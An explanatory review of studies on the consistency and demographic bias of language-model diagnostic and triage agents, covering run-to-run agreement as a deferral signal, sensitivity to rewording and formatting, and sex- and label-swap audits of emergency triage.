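
The main test used 551 of MIRA's cases, all except those with pancreatic cancer. The agent ran on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with downloadable weights, and had up to ten turns per run. Zhang and colleagues then scored each case on several signals that a hospital could calculate without knowing the correct answer.

For the agreement score, a small language model turns each of the five diagnoses into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average similarity of the vectors across all ten pairs of diagnoses. It is 1 if all five diagnoses are the same.

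The internal probability of a diagnosis is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens (words or pieces of words). For a diagnosis of k tokens, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k). A diagnosis whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would score 0.71.

Zhang and colleagues measured the confidence of the agent's language by counting hedging words, such as "may" and "possible", from a list of 35. A text of k words with h hedging words scores 1 − h/(k + 1), so a 99-word explanation with four hedges scores 0.96. The score reflects tone and could differ from the confidence the agent would report if asked.

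Agreement was the best predictor of whether the diagnosis was correct, with an AUC of 0.860. This means that when each of the 499 correct diagnoses was paired with each of the 52 wrong ones, the correct diagnosis had the higher agreement score in about 86% of pairs, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. The AUC was 0.792 for the hedging score of the agent's written reasoning and 0.747 for the internal probability of the diagnosis. Agreement was also the best predictor of a correct diagnosis in three other models.

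A likely reason is that the internal probability comes from a single run. An agent that never asked about a key symptom can still assign a high probability to the diagnosis that fits the remaining facts. The agent asks somewhat different questions in each of the five runs, so agreement between them also tests whether the conclusion depends on how the conversation went.

A stress test supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues removed the medical history from the simulated patient's instructions, so the patient had to invent its symptoms. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and agreement also fell sharply. But the internal probability barely changed, and in pneumonia both it and the confidence of the agent's wording increased. Either signal would have given a doctor little warning that the patient's story was unreliable.

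### What deferral costs

Zhang and colleagues simulated a hospital that accepts the agent's diagnosis if agreement is at least 0.90 and otherwise sends the case to a doctor.

| Cases | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (agreement of 0.90 or more) | 272 | 269 | 3 | 98.9% |
| Deferred to a doctor | 279 | 230 | 49 | 82.4% |
| All | 551 | 499 | 52 | 90.6% |

The paper's abstract gives an overall accuracy of 90.04%, but that figure seems to be for another model, Qwen-3.5. Combining it with the 98.9% would give an accuracy of about 81% on the deferred cases, slightly below the figure from the actual count.

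The agent accepted 272 cases (49.4%) and deferred the rest. Deferral caught 49 of its 52 errors, while deferring the same number of cases at random would have caught about 26. The filter only sorts the agent's diagnoses and does not improve them. The three errors among the accepted cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

The doctors would still review half of all patients, and about one in six of those cases would contain an error. Some of this work is probably unnecessary, because the agreement score also drops when five runs word the same diagnosis differently. It is also unclear how many of the 49 errors the doctors would correct. In the MIRA study, specialists who worked up similar cases themselves were right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for the agent on the deferred cases. Doctors reviewing a finished workup should do better, but they might also overrule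 a correct diagnosis.

More runs make the filter stricter:

| Runs per case | Share accepted | Accuracy of accepted cases | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.7% | 97.5% | 7 |
| 5 | 49.4% | 98.9% | 3 |
| 10 | 46.3% | 99.6% | 1 |

Five runs take about five times as much computing as one. Repeating the conversation is a bigger obstacle, because each run included a new one and a real patient would remember the earlier interviews. A hospital could record one interview and rerun only the reasoning, but this would hide the differences that come from asking other questions, so the AUC of 0.860 might not apply.

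The cutoff doesn't transfer easily either. At a cutoff of 0.85, changing only the small model that compares the diagnoses raised the share of accepted cases from 62.6% to 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on VivaBench, a set of 990 cases based on published case reports, which tend to describe unusual patients, and the AUC was only 0.719. The most accurate cutoff accepted 32.0% of cases, and about one in ten accepted diagnoses was wrong.

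The filter may also work less well for some patients. Accuracy on the hospital cases was lower for older patients than for younger adults, and an exploratory analysis suggested that a fixed agreement threshold carries some of this difference into decisions about whom to defer. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is bias, harder cases or poorer documentation.

### Stable but wrong

Comparing repeated runs can't reveal an error that the agent makes every time. Some of the stable errors in this study were problems with the labels. In one case, the agent repeatedly gave the same diagnosis as the radiology report, epiploic appendagitis, which is an inflammation of small fatty pouches on the colon. The hospital's coding system had no code for this condition, so the record listed diverticulitis and the agent's diagnosis counted as an error.

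Other errors that recurred across runs were real mistakes. On VivaBench, the agent diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. The diagnosis was plausible and familiar, and the agent gave too little weight to the evidence against it.

A weaker model can be about as consistent as a stronger one and still be wrong much more often. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 117 multiple-choice cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with the images described in words. Each model answered as a female doctor, a male doctor and a doctor of unspecified gender. Google's small Gemma-2B was consistent across the three personas in more than 95% of cases, but its average accuracy was only 47.8%. GPT-4.1 was consistent in 97.4% of cases, with an accuracy of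 94.3%.

Liu and colleagues counted a case as consistent if all three personas were right or all three were wrong, so three different wrong answers would also count. Even so, Gemma-2B's result is far from chance. If each persona independently had a 47.8% chance of being right on each case, all three would be right or all three wrong in only about 25% of cases (0.478³ + 0.522³). If Gemma-2B's wrong answers were also the same across personas, a filter that accepted diagnoses when the personas agreed would accept nearly all of them, and about half would be wrong.

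The filter worked for GLM-4.5-Air because most of that model's errors changed from run to run. Before relying on agreement between runs, a hospital would need to test its own model on cases with known answers to check that most of its errors also change.

Answers varied much more across personas on whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis than on the diagnosis itself. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer about gender's relevance under all three personas in only 59% of cases.

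Two versions of a system can also be almost equally consistent but differ in accuracy. The triage system in *ALLMTS* (2026) carries out a written guideline step by step, and it rated the urgency of 47 of 50 scenarios correctly in all ten runs. A version that read the same guideline as a whole was almost as consistent (0.970 against 0.974 on the paper's scale), but it rated only 43 scenarios correctly in all ten runs and got one wrong every time.

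### Steady scores and changing decisions

An agent's overall score can also stay the same while its decisions about individual patients change. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol five times on questions about hospital records. The overall score varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, but only 71% to 85% of the questions, depending on the test, received the same score in all five runs.

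An agent's actions can also change between runs in ways that the score for a single task doesn't show. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the orders that agents filed in a simulated record system. They ran two small open-weight models on 50 tasks, five times each at two levels of randomness. At the higher level, Llama 3.1 8B filed an order at least once in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. The agent filed an order in some runs but not others in 26 tasks, and it recorded a different code, value or dose in 28.

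In 22 of these 43 tasks, all five runs received the same verdict from the benchmark, nearly always a failure. The agents were therefore failing in different ways, and no task passed all five times with a real change in what the agent ordered. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their rates don't generalize and that a leading model might show none of this. The method is still useful because it distinguishes failures that need different fixes, such as a missing referral and a wrong dose.

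The same experiment helps explain why a model's answers can vary even with its randomness turned off. At temperature 0, both models repeated their answers exactly when they handled one request at a time. When other requests were running on the same computer, 4 of 12 test settings produced more than one answer. Grouping requests changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks. A hospital server would normally handle many requests at once, so testing an agent one request at a time may overstate how repeatable it will be in use.

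### Rewordings that keep the evidence

Testing an agent on reworded cases is harder than rerunning the original cases, because the researcher must make sure the new wording contains the same clinical evidence. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) used software to replace medical terms with synonyms. One of its examples replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. A model that answers differently after such a swap may be reacting to a sentence that no longer makes sense.

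That study's results are also milder than its abstract, which describes the models' unpredictability as unacceptable. The study tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 exam questions. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. This share is very unlikely to be diagnostic accuracy, because even the weakest models would then have answered nearly every question correctly. The other measures were similarity to a reference text and whether the model followed the requested format. None of these measures shows how many patients would get a different diagnosis.

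Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, checked their rewordings much more carefully. They used a model to write ten versions of each of 200 medical questions. They then used three other models to check whether each version and the original implied each other, and required at least two to agree. After further checks by language models and a clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings remained. Simpler checks based on vector similarity can miss a decisive word, for example by rating "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as close in meaning. The agreement score used by Zhang and colleagues also relies on vector similarity, so it may overlook a small but important difference between two diagnoses.

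Sixteen open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters then answered the questions. On average, they changed their answer for 7% to 17% of the rewordings, depending on the model and the set of questions. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Random variation between runs can't explain these changes, because the researchers always took the option the model gave the highest probability. Some changes may still have occurred because the top options had nearly equal probabilities, so a slight shift changed the answer.

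Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language caused some of the most changes in the models' answers. Expanding abbreviations or switching between active and passive voice had less effect. The effect of everyday language is worrying for agents that talk to patients, who are much more likely to say "heart attack" than "myocardial infarction". The models' confidence was little help in identifying unstable answers. Mistral 7B, for example, answered 38% of the harder questions correctly, with an average confidence of 91%.

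### Tone, typing and formatting

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would tell patients to stay at home, which exam questions don't show. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing cases in which gender mattered clinically. They made nine kinds of edits to the messages' tone, format and gender cues, then asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med for advice on every version three times.

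The table shows the effects on whether the models advised patients to manage the problem at home. The figures are percentage points above the rate from rerunning the original message, averaged over the four models.

| Edit | Advice changed | Wrongly advised to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
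| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of neighboring rows means little. But all nine edits changed the advice more than a rerun did, and the changes tended toward less care. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so improvements elsewhere must have offset the additional mistakes.

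The effects of extra spaces and changes in capitalization are the strongest evidence that irrelevant details matter. Simple text rules made those edits, so the edits could not have added or removed a symptom. Llama 3 8B, a language model, wrote the colorful and uncertain versions. The colorful cancer messages were about 15% longer than the originals, and a patient who sounds less sure of a symptom has arguably given weaker evidence for it. Some of the effect of these versions could therefore be a reasonable response to different information. The same small model also classified the advice, so its mistakes may have added to the differences.

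Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for women than for men, although they don't indicate a patient's sex. The men and women in the data had different problems, so this gap measures accuracy across the two groups, not whether a man and a woman with the same problem would get different care.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested seven of the edits in simulated consultations, using 1,333 exam and skin disease cases. Diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points in multi-turn conversations. It fell by almost as much, 7.5 points, when the model read a written vignette, which gives little support to their conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse. The task more likely explains why the loss was larger than with the patient messages, since naming a diagnosis is harder than answering a yes-or-no question about a visit.

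Subedi (2025), in *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, initially found no such sensitivity. The study used 52 invented cases, each with four variants that changed the wording or details such as age and country without altering the expected diagnosis. It gave each variant three times to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, for 624 queries per model, and neither model ever changed its diagnosis. Both models were larger than those Alkaeed and colleagues tested, and the cases were probably easier because they included examination findings and relevant test results. Subedi did not measure whether the diagnoses were correct.

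### Edits that change the evidence

The same two models were much less stable when Subedi added details that were supposed to be irrelevant, such as that a patient strongly believed in apple cider vinegar or worried more about missing a yoga class than about chest pain. Gemini changed its diagnosis in four of ten cases and GPT-4o in three. Subedi ran each version only once per model, but neither model had varied in 624 earlier queries, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. With only ten cases, however, Gemini's true rate of changed diagnoses could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

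Some of the added details may also have been relevant. One patient describes chest pain as a balloon popping, which might reasonably make a doctor think of a collapsed lung. A patient who cares more about yoga than about the pain may not be in much pain. Before counting a changed answer as an error, clinicians should judge whether the added detail would influence them too.

Subedi did have physicians judge a further test, in which nine variants of two cases added evidence that should have changed the diagnosis. They rated the response appropriate in six of the nine variants for Gemini and five for GPT-4o. These counts are hard to interpret because the physicians rated nine changes per model, although Gemini had changed its diagnosis in only five variants and GPT-4o in seven. The individual mistakes are more informative. For example, Gemini switched from a heart attack to back strain when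 told that the patient had recently done some heavy lifting, even though the blood markers pointed to the heart. An agent can be wrong either to change or to keep its answer after such edits, so a flip rate is useful only when there is a correct answer for each version.

Removing words is the clearest way to change the evidence. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) compared removing words with adding typos and with substituting words that sound alike, such as "disease" and "decease". A GPT model, Llama and BlueBERT, an older medical language model, judged the mood of tweets, sorted medical abstracts by type of disease and answered questions about clinical notes, so the study doesn't test diagnosis.

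Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 results (56%), and fell to less than half its original level in 15. Many of the 270 results are different measures of the same experiment, which leaves 72 separate combinations. Performance fell by more than half in four of those, always after words had been removed. The highest setting removed half the words, and a doctor would also struggle with such a note. The tasks gave the models no opportunity to ask for the missing information, which would have been the sensible response.

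The improvements need similar caution. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", but the model chose "neoplasm" (a tumor), which is also true. When Joshi scrambled words such as "carcinoma", the model switched to the expected label and its score went up, even though the scrambling had removed the most important fact in the abstract.

### Newer and stronger models

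Stronger models seem to be more stable under rewording. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) gave models that read medical images four equivalent versions of the instructions. Strong models' answers agreed closely across the versions, but in one of the tests the older LLaVA 1.5 scored 0.39 and Janus-Pro 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the persona study, GPT-4.1 was the only model to exceed 90% consistency on whether the patient's gender was relevant.

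Among small models, the pattern is less regular. In tests by Alkaeed and colleagues, medical training made no consistent difference. The most accurate model on the harder questions, a biomedical version of Qwen3 8B, was also the least stable. It was right 72% of the time, but at least one rewording changed whether it was right on 37% of the questions. Qwen2.5 1.5B was the most stable, at 15%, but was right only 29% of the time. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) similarly found that Gemma 2 was the most consistent model tested and the least accurate.

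The text-based rewording studies mostly used models that were small or already old by late 2026, so their percentages probably overstate the problem for the best current agents, though by an unknown amount. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still changed on 15% to 29% of questions when nothing was reworded, and any sensitivity to wording would add to this variation.

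## Cases that differ only in the patient's description

Researchers can audit a model by changing only the patient's age, sex or income in a written case and checking whether its answer changes. If it does, patients with the same complaint may get different care because of who they are. In most of these audits, a single model reads the case and makes a decision, so they test the last step of an agent's work but not the questions it would ask first.

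### How to audit a single model

Young and Matthews follow the usual procedure. They take a real emergency record and add an invented first name. In one example, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, has abdominal pain and is breathing 46 times a minute. The second version describes DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same complaint, vital signs and drugs. Both names come from lists matched to the patient's recorded race, so the swap changes the apparent sex but not the apparent race. The model rates each version in a separate request.

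They first set aside 22 of their 9,368 cases, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints, because a swap would make no sense. How a label is added to a case also matters. In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, an early test, researchers added a sentence telling the model to notice that the patient was Black. Triage notes aren't written that way, and a model might respond to the hint that race is being tested.

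### Nine models and 32 descriptions

The largest audit of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mahmud Omar and his co-authors gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 different patient backgrounds while keeping its clinical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations from nine models (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025).

The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. They were also more likely to recommend CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns held in all nine models, and that the models recommended mental health assessments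 for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

With 1.7 million answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its p-value. A sixfold difference is very large, but it isn't typical. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* used a similar design with ten models and 136,000 responses. It also found the clearest differences in mental health assessments, but the odds of the models recommending one were only 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for the control group. If the models recommended an assessment for 20% of the control group, they would recommend one for about 29% of Black unhoused patients.

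Newer models don't necessarily do better. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, 500 emergency cases, each in one unlabeled version and 32 versions with different patient labels. They found no improvement over GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures. It recommended mental health screening for every patient with certain LGBTQIA+ labels, whatever their symptoms, while GPT-4o recommended it for 41% to 73% of patients in comparable groups.

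### Why more care is not simply a benefit

A model that gives a marginalized group more urgent care can still be biased, because the extra care can harm those patients or others. An emergency department has a limited number of beds and staff, so moving one patient up makes another wait longer. Invasive procedures can cause bleeding or infection. A psychiatric referral prompted by a patient's sexual orientation does not improve care for a broken wrist. A mental health assessment can also delay the search for a physical cause, and it leaves an entry in the record that later staff will read.

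Omar and colleagues found that GPT-5 rated patients from several marginalized groups as more urgent but recommended advanced testing for them less often. A patient treated this way would be seen sooner but might go home without the scan that would have found the problem.

### Swapping sex in 9,346 emergency cases

The Mount Sinai audit covers many labels and decisions, while EQUITRIAGE, by Young and Matthews, looks at sex and triage in more depth. It tested five models on 9,346 pairs of cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, with randomness turned off. The table shows each model's flip rate and its directional ratio, which is above 1 when more flips go against women. The last two columns show the same measures after the researchers "blinded" the cases by removing name, age and sex.

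| Model | Flip rate | Directional ratio | Flip rate, blinded | Directional ratio, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models respond to gender more than random variation would explain, because all five exceeded a 5% threshold set in advance. But they measured random variation by rerunning cases only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 repeated cases got a different level. Their blinded cases provide a rough estimate for the other models. Removing name, age and sex makes the two versions of a case identical, so any difference in the level a model assigns them is random.

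By that standard, the conclusion holds for Gemini and probably for GPT-4.1 Nano. The other three models changed their answers about as often, or more often, when the two versions were identical. Identical complete cases may produce somewhat fewer changes, since a case without an age is more ambiguous. Nemotron gave different levels to the same text 63.5% of the time, so its 43.8% flip rate is poor evidence of gender bias. Its randomness was supposedly off, so the inconsistency may come from a fault in how the online service ran the model or how the researchers' software read its answers.

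DeepSeek is still the clearest case of bias in the study. Random flips should go against women and men equally often, and in the blinded pairs they did. With the labels in place, about 765 flips went against the woman and 355 against the man. The excess of about 410 is 4.4% of all pairs, compared with about 1.7% for Gemini. A hospital that compared only DeepSeek's two flip rates, 12.0% and 11.9%, would have missed this bias.

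The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where 91 of DeepSeek's flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. The ratios for psychiatric complaints were only 1.45 and 1.20, although Young and Matthews had also expected a large difference there. The imbalance also varied with age, but differently for each model. Gemini's ratio rose from 0.91 in patients under 45 to 2.13 in those 65 and over, while DeepSeek's was highest in middle age, at 2.90.

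These tests measure how a model rates a short text, which doesn't show what a nurse can see, such as whether the patient looks gray or can walk to the chair. Even the best model, Gemini, matched the nurse's level in only 44.3% of cases. It assigned level 1 to 1.6% of cases, while nurses assigned it to 16.8% of the sample.

### Why DeepSeek still looked well calibrated

DeepSeek's triage levels predicted hospital admission almost equally well for women and men. At each level, admission rates for the two sexes differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, tied with Gemini for the smallest gap in the study. But DeepSeek also had the strongest bias against women of the models studied, which an audit that checked only calibration would have missed.

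For example, suppose a model puts 500 women in level 2, where 58% need admission, and 400 in level 3, where 43% do. It then wrongly moves 40 women from level 2 to level 3, and half of them need admission. The admission rate becomes 270 out of 460, or 58.7%, in level 2 and 192 out of 440, or 43.6%, in level 3. The 40 women wait longer, but both rates change by less than one percentage point.

The study's use of pairs may have made the gap even smaller. Its wording suggests that the female and male groups each included the relabeled versions. If so, both groups contained the same patients with the same outcomes, and their admission rates could differ only because of flips. Real women and men in an emergency department have different illnesses, so the calibration gap there could be larger.

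The average gap between the sexes also revealed little. The share of patients given level 1 or 2 differed by at most 2.4 percentage points in any model, well within the 5-point limit that Young and Matthews set.

### What the remedies did

Blinding reduced Gemini's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, but this was almost inevitable, because blinding makes the paired cases identical and a consistent model gives the same answer to the same text. The loss of accuracy is more informative. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the nurses and 0 is chance, Gemini's score fell from 0.598 to 0.584 and DeepSeek's from 0.535 to 0.446. Blinding also removed the patient's age, which a doctor would want to know about someone with chest pain.

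Paired cases can't show whether removing the patient's sex from records would protect real women. Hospitals can't delete the medical history, and women's records may still differ from men's in their drugs, past diagnoses and wording. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 indirect details about patients, each in a positive and a negative version, and found that they too could lead to discriminatory triage.

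Young and Matthews also tried to find out which part of the label mattered. With DeepSeek, changing only the stated sex gave a directional ratio of 1.57, while changing only the name, to another typical of the same sex and race, gave 1.02. Removing first names would therefore not be enough to remove the effect. When they removed name and sex but kept age, a ratio of 1.25 remained, which they attribute to age. That explanation is doubtful because both patients in a pair are the same age, so their texts would again be identical. The 1.25 seems to come from comparing blinded cases with the labeled originals, rather than from directly comparing a woman with a man.

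For Gemini, changing the sex alone flipped 19.2% of cases and changing the name alone flipped 18.5%, but changing both flipped only 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and sex make the model's answers more stable. A simpler explanation is that they ran the sex-only and name-only tests through a different online service from the main study. A third test on that service, with name and sex removed, flipped a similar 18.0%, so much of the extra flipping may come from the service.

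An instruction to ignore demographics had mixed effects. It lowered Gemini's directional ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without reducing its accuracy, but barely changed DeepSeek's (2.15 to 2.12). Flip rates rose to 34.3% for Mistral and 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano, roughly triple their previous levels or more. UCSF CODEX reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in the Mount Sinai audit. A hospital would have to test such an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

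Asking the models to reason step by step lowered agreement with the nurses for all five and raised flip rates for four. DeepSeek's flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. With so many more flips, its excess against women roughly doubled, from 4.4% to 8.6% of pairs, even though its directional ratio fell to 1.35.

The fifth model, Gemini, stayed at a flip rate of about 12% only because it put 93% of patients in level 1. Young and Matthews think that listing a patient's risks one at a time makes a model treat each as a reason for more urgency. Some of the collapse could also come from cut-off answers. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and if an answer was cut off before giving a triage level, their software may have picked up another number from the text. The result comes from one prompt and models that weren't built for extended reasoning, so it doesn't show that newer reasoning models have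 the same problem.

### A headache with two explanations

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, offers an explanation of why a model would rate a woman's case as less urgent, for one set of symptoms. The patient has had a constant headache for two weeks that painkillers don't relieve, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Wong gave this description to three models 30 times for each combination of age and sex. The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency room.

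| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Possible causes include a tumor and idiopathic intracranial hypertension, in which the pressure rises without an identifiable cause. The latter is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Wong proposes that the models settle on this diagnosis for young women and recommend an ordinary appointment, because doctors usually manage the condition outside the hospital, but are more likely to attribute a man's symptoms to a tumor and send him to the emergency room. At 65 the condition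 is rare in both sexes, and the gap in recommendations disappears.

Gemini's answers fit this well. It gave the diagnosis to all the women aged 25 and 38, to 77% of the men aged 25, and to none of the patients aged 65. Claude's answers fit less well. It named the condition for all the 25-year-old women and 87% of the 38-year-old women, but sent 7% of the 25-year-olds and 100% of the 38-year-olds to the emergency room. Since the diagnosis rate differed so little, age must also have affected the urgency Claude assigned to the same condition.

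Wong's answer format required models to give the diagnosis before the urgency. Reversing that order would test the explanation further. If the gap shrank, that would be good evidence that the diagnosis drives the urgency decision.

Thirty runs of the same description show only how a model responds to that description, so the study's p-values don't extend to headaches in general. In EQUITRIAGE, an earlier Gemini model was slightly more likely to favor women than men under 45, the opposite of the pattern here. The direction of bias can depend on the complaint, even within one family of models.

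### When a difference is justified

The models were right that idiopathic intracranial hypertension is more common in young women. A difference in prevalence can justify a different decision only if it is large enough to matter.

Suppose a patient has probability p of a dangerous illness. Let H be the harm of making an ill patient wait, and C the cost of rushing a patient who turns out not to be ill. Rushing is the better choice when

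p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C/(C + H).

If the harm of waiting is 49 times the harm of a false alarm, a patient should go straight in when the probability of an emergency is above 1/50, or 2%. If chest pain with a given set of symptoms signaled a heart attack in 12% of men and 6% of women, both the man and the woman should go straight in, even though he is twice as likely to be having one. Different decisions would be justified if the figures were 3% and 1%, and can be justified for ectopic pregnancy, where one of the two probabilities is zero.

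A model that always goes by the most likely diagnosis will get Wong's case wrong. That diagnosis may well differ between a young woman and a young man. But the condition can cause permanent vision loss, and doctors can't call the pressure idiopathic until a scan has ruled out a tumor or a clot, so Wong argues that both patients need urgent investigation.

That argument is persuasive, but the study doesn't establish how quickly the patient needed to be seen. No clinicians rated the case, and Wong acknowledges that the correct rate of emergency referral is unknown. Many of the appointments that the models recommended for women were described in terms such as "urgent evaluation". An eye clinic visit the next morning might be adequate, in which case the models were overcautious with men, but either way they recommended different care for two patients in the same danger.

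The same reasoning applies to chest pain. Heart attacks are less common in younger women than in men of the same age, but Young and Matthews cite research in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died in the hospital at more than twice the rate of men their age. Because a heart attack is less likely in these women but more often fatal, the decision may be the same for both sexes.

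Income is harder to defend as a reason for a different scan. Poorer people tend to have more serious illness, so if income were evidence at all, it would usually favor more testing for them. Housing can matter because a patient without a home can't follow advice to rest at home and come back if they get worse. That might justify an extra night in the hospital, but not an automatic psychiatric assessment.

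### Labels that change more than intended

It is especially hard to judge whether a difference is justified when the edit has altered the medical facts. This happened in the exam-question study by Purkayastha and colleagues, where the answer changed in 20.3% of comparisons. One question described a 25-year-old woman who has double vision when she looks sideways. Software put "A 45-year-old white male presents with" in front of her description, and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, changed its answer. The edited question gave conflicting descriptions of the patient, which a doctor would also want clarified.

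The study ran its models with some randomness but didn't report how often their answers to unlabeled questions changed between runs. Its ten runs of every question could have provided that figure. It also compared all six labeled versions with a single unlabeled answer, so one unusual unlabeled answer could count as six changes.

The reported rates are also inconsistent. The six models' rates range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%, but each model made 900 comparisons, so the average should equal the overall rate of 20.3%. The higher figures may count questions on which at least one label changed the answer. The study shows that adding such a line can change a model's answers, but not how much of the change is due to race or sex.

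### Frequent visitors and psychiatric histories

A Dallas study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* tests the effect of details in a record that staff often hold against patients. It avoided the question of which answer is right by checking what later happened to the patients. UT Southwestern announced the study on October 20 in *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026).

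*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study that used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The researchers paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, where only one later deteriorated, and asked models which patient to see first. With neutral records, the models picked the right patient more often than chance. The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

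Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department made every model more likely to choose the wrong person, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. The figure for a history of psychiatric emergencies was up to 9.5%. Both percentages are worst results, not averages, and results varied a lot between models. Details about race, language or insurance did not cause consistent harmful changes.

This is stronger evidence of harm than a flip rate, because each counted change moved priority away from a patient who got worse. However, the researchers added the details only to those patients' records. If they had added the same details to the other patient's record, a model that treated them as signs of lower risk would have made more correct choices. The experiment shows that the labels can lead a model to overlook a sick patient, but it doesn't show that ignoring a genuine psychiatric history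 would improve the model's decisions overall.

The comparison of wording partly addresses this. A stigmatizing description did more harm than a neutral one in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the neutral example in Alexander's report, an established patient with several chronic conditions, also indicates that the patient is ill, so the difference may not come entirely from tone.

The result adds to the concern about unnecessary mental health assessments. If an agent sends someone for a psychiatric evaluation because of their sexual orientation, the visit becomes part of their medical history, which could lower their priority if they later come in with chest pain.

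### How human triage compares

Nurses' decisions also vary with the patient's description, though this is harder to measure in people because a nurse can't meet the same patient once as a woman and once as a man. In *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities by Race* (2026), researchers filmed actors in White, Black and Hispanic versions of four emergency cases. They showed each of 191 nurses one randomly chosen version of each case.

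The nurses under-triaged 18% of the White patients, 22% of the Black patients and 24% of the Hispanic patients. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). After adjustment for the actor's sex and for differences between cases, nurses and hospitals, the odds of under-triage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.002 to 2.82). The odds for Black patients were 1.53 times as high as for White patients, a result compatible with no difference. Only 24% of the invited nurses took part. Each version of a case also had its own actor, so a small difference in how comfortable the actors looked could be mistaken for an effect of ethnicity.

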